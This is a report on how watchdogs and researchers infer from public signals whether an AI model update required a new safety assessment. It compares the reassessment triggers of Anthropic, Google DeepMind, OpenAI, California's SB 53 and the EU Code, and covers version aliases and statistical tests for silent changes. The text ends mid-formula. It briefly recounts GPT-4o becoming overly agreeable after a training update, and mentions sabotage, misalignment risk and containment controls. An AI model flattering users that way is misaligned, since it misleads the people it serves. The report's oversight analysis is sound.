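# Inferring from public signals whether an AI model update required a new safety assessment

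## What outsiders are trying to find out when a model is updated

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new versions every few weeks or months. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, when it tests, and how it responds to the results. A framework usually contains a reassessment trigger, a condition under which an update requires a new safety assessment. Whether an update met the condition depends on what the company changed, and companies often disclose little about that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups therefore try to infer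 whether a new assessment was required from what they can see, such as a version name, a jump in test scores, a price cut or a spokesperson's remark.

In California, the answer now has legal consequences. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

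### How developers make and alter a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and training adjusts them. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network on enormous quantities of text, images and other data to produce a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A new base model can be more capable in many subjects at once, including virology and computer intrusion, so a safety team may learn very little about it from tests on the old one.

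The developer then refines the base model by post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains the network further on examples from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, it rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, which works especially well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Post-training usually needs less computation than pretraining, so a developer can post-train the same base model several times and sell each result as a new version.

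Post-training can raise dangerous capabilities too, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only to approved customers, as purpose-trained for work such as reproducing vulnerabilities and validating exploits. Post-training also shapes which requests a model refuses, so it can make dangerous help available to users even if the model has learned nothing new. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined saved copies of the open model OLMo 3 from successive training stages and found that measured safety changed between them. The study counted unsafe answers, which doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

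A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use more computation for each answer. This test-time compute may go into a longer chain of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers) or into several attempts in parallel. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes one such option, Deep Think, as a setting meant to improve how the model solves complex problems while answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) raises the concern, without measuring it, that extra computation may increase the potential for misuse in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company can therefore truthfully tell outsiders that an upgraded product runs on the same model, even though the product may be able to do things it could not do before.

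According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Outsiders who look only for signs of a new base model will therefore miss many important updates.

Developers deploy a model with other software around it. The system prompt is the instructions that the developer inserts before the user's first message. Rewriting it mostly changes tone, format and which requests the model refuses, although a good prompt can also bring out abilities that a poor one does not. Tools, such as web search or code execution, add further abilities, and so does scaffolding, the code that lets a model plan and act over many steps. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations that pair existing models with a harness for clinical questions and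 a dedicated index of medical sources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats all of these as ways to raise capability substantially. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework to show that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test.

The last category is changes in how the company serves the model, meaning how it runs the finished network for customers. The best-known example is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and one terabyte at 8 bits, so it runs on fewer chips and usually faster. Rounding discards information, and the model's ability normally stays about the same or drops a little. Quantisation, new hardware and a faster queue are therefore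 unlikely to make a model more dangerous, although cheaper serving lets a developer use more test-time compute for the same money.

Bug fixes are an odd exception. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, but results improved on visual tasks, including computer use. OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their own evaluations. Any test of visual ability that used the faulty encoding would have understated what the models could do.

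### Names and documents

To identify a model, an outsider needs to know whether its name is a snapshot identifier or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier, usually a dated one, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. An alias is a general name that the developer can point at a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI routes the alias gpt-5.6 to gpt-5.6-sol, and it changed the snapshot behind another alias, chat-latest, four times between late June and late November 2026. A researcher who tested chat-latest in July and again in September tested two different snapshots. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer asks for a dated GPT-5 snapshot so that the model's behaviour cannot change after researchers have published results on it.

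A developer normally publishes a system card with a major release, reporting its tests and safeguards. Google calls this a model card. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google agreed in 2023 that such reports should cover the safety evaluations it had carried out, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google publishes the full results in separate safety reports and summaries in the model cards (Google DeepMind, *Frontier safety*). Cards for smaller updates can contain little detail. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable usage and the approach to evaluation.

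The cards are based on the companies' safety frameworks, which twelve companies had by December 2025. METR found commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of them, with wording that ranges from numerical multiples to phrases like "material increase in performance". Most of the frameworks also define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon) at which the company promises stronger protections. In a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover what the companies wrote, not what they do. They also criticised the commitments as often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a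 company has kept them.

### Who watches

Outsiders differ considerably in how much access they have to AI companies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that campaigns for stricter standards, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and what the group regards as violations. It works largely from published documents and companies' replies to its questions. Gallagher describes the group's main cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

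Individual commentators read the same documents and sometimes dispute a company's interpretation of its own rules. OpenAI defended the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its coding models, by calling a passage of its framework ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded it was not. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index publish comparative grades. Academic auditors query the models themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks over time which of more than 400 social issues a model refuses to write about.

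Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute can also test a model themselves when developers give them access, which happens sometimes. Google had given the UK institute access to earlier Gemini models, but in April 2025 it would not tell Nolan and Kahn whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The four questions

An outsider has to answer four questions, in order, to conclude from a public signal that a developer skipped a required assessment.

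1. Did the model change?
2. How did it change, and by how much?
3. Does a change of that kind and size meet the wording of a trigger?
4. Did the developer carry out the assessment?

Each question depends on the answers before it. If nothing changed, or if the change was too small to meet any trigger, no assessment was required, so the lack of one isn't evidence of a violation. "Change" here includes more than changes to the weights, since some triggers also cover new settings, tools or conditions of use.

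The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Anyone can query a model and compare its scores, but deciding whether an improvement was "material" takes judgement, and careful readers may disagree. The assessment takes place inside the company. Uncertainty also accumulates across the four steps, so someone who is 80% confident of each step, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% confident that a breach occurred (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

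Outsiders can correctly infer that an update required a new safety assessment and still be wrong to conclude that the company skipped it. Suppose a company called Larch sells a model named Larch 4. It runs two more months of reinforcement learning on the same base model and releases Larch 4.1, which solves 55% of a public set of hacking exercises, up from 30% for Larch 4. Larch's framework requires a new risk assessment after any material increase in performance, and this increase qualifies. In the two weeks before release, Larch's safety team runs the full set of tests, concludes that the model is still below the company's danger threshold, and files the report internally. Neither the framework nor any law requires Larch to publish it. A watchdog that saw a large improvement, a clear requirement and no published report would be wrong to announce a breach.

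### Not done, or not published

Anyone can check whether the company published an assessment. If it didn't, that is only weak evidence that it did no assessment, because outsiders can't see the company's internal work.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had been tested before release and that a report was coming, but a week later there was still no card. If the spokesperson was right, the assessment existed and only its publication was late. The delay may still have broken a separate promise, because the commitments Google signed at the White House in July 2023 included publishing reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

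Sometimes a developer says openly that it has not repeated the safety assessment. In its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable and Pro had reached none of the critical levels in Google's framework. Critics can dispute that reasoning, but they don't have to guess whether Google did a new assessment.

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in September 2026 is harder to classify. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories of risk and giving it a tier in each. Forlini reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers, although OpenAI did publish evaluations under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. Readers can see that the cards omit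 the tiers, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally. The same problem arose in the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, where Google said it had conducted additional safety evaluations.

Outside testers could close some of this gap if developers named them. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the Gemini 3 model card did not name its external testers. He argued that known testers could confirm the basic facts Google reported as soon as the model was released, even if their own detailed reports took longer.

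## What the trigger clauses say and which parts can be checked from outside

Every reassessment trigger compares an updated model with an earlier model or an earlier date. To apply a trigger, outsiders need the quantities that the developer uses. Some are visible, such as the date on a published report. Others are estimable, meaning that outsiders can approximate them from public evidence, perhaps with a large error. The rest are hidden in the developer's records or depend on what its staff expected or concluded.

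Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all began with numerical triggers and later replaced them with words such as "material" and "significant". Outsiders could never observe most of the numbers, so they lost less from the change than it might seem.

### Anthropic's numerical triggers

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to evaluate them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

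Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an increase of K in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Better training methods can therefore increase effective compute, as can larger training runs.

To calculate K, a developer first works out how performance rises with training compute when its methods stay the same. It then measures the new model's performance and reads off how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that level. The last step is a division:

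K = C* / C₀

Here C₀ is the compute used to train the baseline model, and C* is the compute that the old methods would have needed to match the new model. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company, trained the base model of Larch 4 with 10²⁵ calculations. It trains the next base model with twice as many and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each calculation. The new model performs as well as one trained by the old methods with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, so K is 4. Larch has reached a fourfold trigger although it only doubled its compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) multiplies the two factors in the same way in an example where three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency give a ninefold effective increase.

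Outsiders usually don't know C₀ or the curve that relates compute to performance, and they don't have the tests. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science, but didn't publish the weights in the policy. It called the measurement an open research question and reserved the right to switch to a similar metric. At best, outsiders can therefore estimate effective compute from public benchmark scores, which may have little relation to Anthropic's mix.

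The definition is also limited because it refers to pretrained models, and Anthropic planned to track the number during pretraining, but most updates come from later training. Version 2.2 covers those updates with a separate test based on time.

### How version 2.2 worked

Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

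1. The model did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance through better prompts or scaffolding. Anthropic said it measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A model that met neither of the two conditions needed no further testing, so evidence that Anthropic had skipped the full assessment for an update would not show anything improper unless one of them held.

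Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed, so several small updates could together trigger a new assessment. Suppose a developer releases three updates after a comprehensive assessment, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the model before it. No single update comes near a factor of four, but together they multiply effective compute by 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7, or about 4.9, so the third would have triggered an assessment under Anthropic's rule. An outsider who compared each release only with its predecessor would have missed this. Outsiders can use the right baseline only if the company publishes which model was last comprehensively assessed.

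Even a clear trigger didn't set a firm deadline. Anthropic wrote that it should "ideally" finish the testing and the resulting decision within about a month of reaching the threshold. The comprehensive assessment produced a Capability Report, which went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to the board if those two decided to deploy. Anthropic promised to publish key materials with sensitive information removed. Outsiders could check for those materials, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had met the one-month target.

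Outsiders can't reliably check whether a company has met a time-based trigger, because the interval starts and ends with events inside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days later than the three-month interval allowed. It said that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that the policy's definition of the interval was ambiguous. The breach is public because Anthropic disclosed it, and nobody outside could have detected it without knowing when both rounds of evaluation had ended.

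The same review also found failures unrelated to timing. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, and leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. An evaluation can therefore be on time and still fall short of what the company promised. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, but harder for an outsider to judge for the missing techniques.

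In response, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024. It argued, reasonably, that the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. The longer interval also meant that a series of post-trained updates could continue for twice as long before the time test required a new assessment.

### From numbers to the company's judgement

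Anthropic dropped both numerical tests on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It replaced them with a promise to issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and to publish an additional discussion whenever it released a model that it determined to be significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report.

Four revisions followed between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Version 3.4, the last of them, requires an off-cycle analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (an AI system sabotaging important work) and automated research and development. With revisions this frequent, a later version may well exist, and an outsider judging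 a particular release should use the version in force on the day. That version is easy to identify because Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect and to log the changes.

The words "we determine" make the trigger depend on a judgement that outsiders can't see. If Anthropic releases an update and publishes no off-cycle analysis, outsiders can't tell whether it broke its promise or concluded that the update wasn't significantly more capable. A watchdog could show that the model scored much higher on public tests and argue that no reasonable company would have reached that conclusion. But this is an accusation of bad judgement, and the clause leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

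It is also unclear which gains count. The policy's table of capability thresholds has four rows: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. There is no separate row for computer intrusion. Larch 4.1's jump from 30% to 55% on hacking exercises plainly met Larch's imaginary trigger, but it might not meet Anthropic's unless the model had also improved more generally.

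The baseline has changed too. Version 3.0 compared a new model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.3, of May 2026, Anthropic refined its approach to off-cycle updates, and under the current wording the comparison includes any model whose risks the company has analysed in a system card or another public document. A series of modest updates, each with its own system card, could therefore add up to a large change without any one of them being significantly more capable than the last. The rule no longer adds up small steps as version 2.2 did, although the effect is limited because the baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes a risk analysis.

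When Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders cannot see when it makes that determination, so they cannot tell when the 30 days start.

Version 3.4's trigger leads to a published document, which outsiders can check more easily than the internal assessment that version 2.2's trigger led to. The regular reports are easier still to check, since anyone can count the months between them. Anthropic published its first under the new policy in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Each report covers all publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so an outsider can look up whether a given update is in it. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, so an update without its own section isn't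 necessarily missing.

An earlier promise shows how a judgement-based trigger works when the company accepts that a model has met it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. On 10 February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders could confirm that the report existed without having to decide what "clearly" meant. If Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 was only slightly better, outsiders would have had little evidence for checking that decision.

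Anthropic had reasons for the change besides convenience. It wrote in version 3.0 that it could not yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that it preferred to require a strong argument for safety. It had already said that ruling out one threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, required more subjective assessments than it would like. Effective compute was also badly measured, and a precise trigger based on a badly measured quantity can give false comfort.

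Critics worried more about who would hold the company to its commitments. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He described it as a plan of action and advised readers to plan accordingly, though he counted the periodic Risk Reports among the most important soft commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Both criticisms concern the whole policy, but Mowshowitz's applies especially to a trigger that depends on the company's own finding.

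Third-party review could partly make up for this. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside reviewer to check whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer with access to internal records could see when Anthropic reached a determination and what evidence it had. Because the review will cover only procedure, it could establish that Anthropic made a determination but not whether the determination was right.

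### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a numerical trigger much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a stated aim, which is weaker than a promise. The second interval was ambiguous because "three months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months, which outsiders could count, or the amount of improvement a team would normally make in three months, which they had no way to measure.

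Google had replaced the numbers by version 3 (September 2025). It carries out a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and a further assessment of any later version of that model that has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1 keeps this wording.

The conditions are joined by "or", so either one is enough. An update that scores no higher on existing tests could still qualify if it let the model do something new, such as operate a computer. New capabilities are often visible because companies advertise them. The framework doesn't define "meaningful", so readers can disagree about whether a new capability meets that standard.

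Outsiders can partly judge whether an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google publishes benchmark scores with its major releases, and independent testers produce more, so the size of an improvement can usually be roughly estimated. But outsiders don't know how large an increase Google regards as material. The wording also doesn't specify what kind of performance counts. If general performance counts, a large gain in mathematics could trigger an assessment of biological and cyber risks. If only performance on dangerous tasks counts, most public benchmarks are indirect evidence. The wording favours the broader reading because it isn't restricted to dangerous tasks, but a company could reasonably argue that the purpose of a risk assessment supports the narrower one.

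This clause is still easier for outsiders to apply than Anthropic's current one, because its condition doesn't depend on the company's own determination. A critic can argue that a performance increase was material even if Google disagrees, as happened with Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The framework also requires an assessment for all "new frontier models", regardless of how much better they are, but for "subsequent versions" only if they meet the test. Google decides what to call its products, so outsiders need evidence beyond the name to know which rule applies.

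### OpenAI

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after every more than twofold increase in effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough. The twofold threshold was the lowest of the three developers' compute thresholds. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative example, a developer would reach OpenAI's twofold threshold in just under four months, Anthropic's fourfold threshold in about seven and a half, and Google's sixfold threshold in nearly ten. At that rate, Anthropic's and Google's time-based rules would have required an evaluation before their compute-based rules did.

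Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made a "major algorithmic breakthrough." Companies keep their best training methods secret, and a sudden improvement could also come from more data or more computation.

OpenAI removed the twofold rule in version 2 (April 2025). The new version covers several kinds of release, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability.

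The word "unexpectedly" makes the test depend on OpenAI's forecast, which outsiders can't see. Suppose an update raises the share of problems solved by 20 percentage points. If OpenAI had expected 5 points, the increase was unexpected. If it had expected 20, the clause on incremental updates, read literally, might not apply, however large the gain. OpenAI would presumably classify a planned gain of that size as a new frontier model, which a different part of the framework covers, but outsiders can't see that decision either.

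Outsiders can more easily check a different provision in version 2. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing the weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Customers see such changes immediately. A critic and the company can still disagree about whether the old reports apply, but they can both refer to the same public event.

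Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

It remains unclear whether the rewrite has appeared. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment on 18 November. Under these measures, OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The measures cover how OpenAI contains a model while handling it, not when an update needs a new assessment, so it would be premature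 to treat them as a replacement for version 2's wording on incremental updates.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the subject of the Midas Project's September complaint, has a separate trigger that applies to "each new model". This sounds more absolute than the Preparedness Framework's trigger because it sets no minimum increase in capability. Whether it covers an update depends on whether the revised version counts as a new model.

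### California's rule on modified models

California's SB 53 imposes a legal duty on top of the companies' own promises. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

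An outsider can see at once whether a company published something on release day. It is harder to tell whether the modification was substantial, because the statute doesn't define the term. Instead, it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that it has modified a model enough to owe a new report. Each company therefore writes its own test, which outsiders can apply if it is precise. If the test is vague, they are left to argue about what its words mean, though they can also criticise the vagueness.

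SB 53 also makes the published frameworks binding, so a voluntary promise to reassess can become enforceable. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach.

An outsider can't assume that a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also breaks California law, because the policy says that Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider list of criticisms with a list of points in the company's favor, including SB 53.

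### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. The code's trigger for updates is the broadest discussed here. Developers that sign it must update their Model Report, the document in which they justify a model's risks to the regulator, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, access to new tools, or more computation at the time of use. The duty can therefore apply even when an upgraded product runs on the same weights.

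If a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market and the change requires an updated report, the developer must complete the report and the full risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for cases such as a model that hasn't changed.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they set themselves. They can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or several other measures. The code allows the numerical triggers that the companies have been abandoning, but it doesn't prescribe any number.

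A model derived from one the developer has already assessed may qualify for a simpler procedure if it is similarly safe or safer. Among other conditions, it should score no higher than the original on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model is the obvious candidate. Outsiders can check public benchmarks for signs that a supposedly weaker derivative is stronger than the original, although the developer may use other tests.

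The European Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so an update doesn't become a new model with new duties just because it has a new name or version number.

Developers send the Model Report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, so the code helps outsiders less than its breadth suggests. If a company updates a model and publishes no new report, the AI Office may still have received one before release. The AI Office is much better placed than any outside watchdog to know whether the company wrote a report at all.

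The table sorts the quantities in all these clauses by what an outsider can find out about them.

| What the clause depends on | Where it appears | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Time between published reports | Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Visible |
| Time between internal evaluations | Anthropic version 1 | Hidden unless the company gives the dates |
| Multiple of effective compute | Early versions at all three companies; Anthropic until February 2026 | Estimable, with large errors |
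| "Material" increase in performance | Google versions 3 and 3.1 | Increase estimable; required size hidden |
| "Unexpectedly significant" increase | OpenAI version 2 | Increase estimable; company's expectation hidden |
| Company's finding that a model is significantly more capable | Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Hidden unless announced |
| New tools or conditions of use | OpenAI version 2; EU code | Often visible; importance disputable |
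| "Substantially modified" model | SB 53 | Extent of change estimable; company's test visible in its framework |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

Compliance can be hard to judge even when no quantities are hidden. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics had the relevant facts about GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about whether the company had broken its rules. The dispute concerned safeguards rather than reassessment. OpenAI had evaluated the model and published a system card, and nobody needed to guess how much the model had changed.

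OpenAI released the coding model on 5 February and, as a precaution, treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework begins to require special protections. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that these protections included safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developers hadn't intended. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, so the watchdog concluded that the company had violated both its framework and SB 53.

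OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities instead of autonomy itself, and that internal experts had confirmed this judgement. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it complied with the law.

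As the previous section noted, Mowshowitz and Adler found the passage clear. OpenAI's finding on autonomy relies on internal evidence, but the main dispute was over how to read the passage. The critics read it as requiring the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model was autonomous. More information about GPT-5.3-Codex would not have settled which reading was correct, and under SB 53 an authoritative answer would require a case brought by the attorney general.

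When someone accuses a company of skipping a reassessment, the parties can disagree about what "material increase in performance" or "unexpectedly significant" means and about how large the change was. The dispute over the Preparedness Framework was simpler in one respect, because OpenAI had publicly assigned the capability level that the passage concerned.

Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for treating safety frameworks the same way. The company chose the words, could have asked outsiders which ones were unclear, and can revise them whenever it likes. If ambiguity always excuses the company, it has little reason to write clearly. But the rule would fall hardest on companies that make detailed promises, since a company that promises almost nothing leaves little to dispute. A regulator that adopted this rule would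 probably also have to set minimum requirements for what a framework contains.

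## Detecting that a model has changed: version names and tests on its answers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, but developers also change models that customers are already using, sometimes without telling anyone. An outsider who suspects such a change can look for evidence in the names and codes developers give their models, and in the models' answers.

### Names, aliases and fingerprints

A new dated identifier is good evidence of a change, because the developer is declaring that it now offers a different fixed version. The identifier does not show how large the change is, since a developer can use the same format for a new base model and for a small correction to an old one.

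An undated model name is not necessarily an alias. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on what their public documents and APIs reveal about updates. They note that Anthropic has left dates out of its identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation, although each identifier still refers to a single fixed snapshot.

The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A careful reader could track them through DeepSeek's release notes. This isn't always possible with other developers, as only two of the nine published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a changelog, but mostly for launches and prices, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so another scorer might have reached slightly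 different totals.

Some API responses also contain a code for the system that produced them. OpenAI's code, system_fingerprint, represents the software, hardware and settings that run the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 observations of this field for six model names over two months, and concluded that none of the names, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify one configuration. A new fingerprint is therefore poor evidence of new weights, since OpenAI may have just moved requests to different machines. An unchanged fingerprint is also weak evidence that the weights are the same, because OpenAI fills in the field and outsiders can't check it.

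People who use a chat product usually have even less information about which version they are using. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. Further training can require a new safety assessment, but the product was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

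A new system prompt can be just as hard to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified prompt three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.

An outsider who knows which snapshot an API offers may still be unable to match it to a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions.

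Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders verify that the model behind an identifier is the one the developer assessed. Such verification seems technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so different contents produce a different code.

### Comparing answers before and after

Outsiders who don't want to rely on labels can test the model itself. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model will often answer the same prompt in different ways. A two-sample test deals with this by estimating whether two collections of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. An outsider could apply it to a suspected update as follows:

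1. Before the update, collect several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts.
2. After the update, collect the same number again with the same prompts and settings.
3. Calculate a distance between the two collections.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to learn how large a distance chance alone produces.

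The outsider has to collect the first set of answers before the model changes. Someone who starts only after hearing complaints can run the test only if the old snapshot is still available or somebody saved its answers.

The distance that Gao and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If P is the old model's distribution of answers and Q is the new model's, then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

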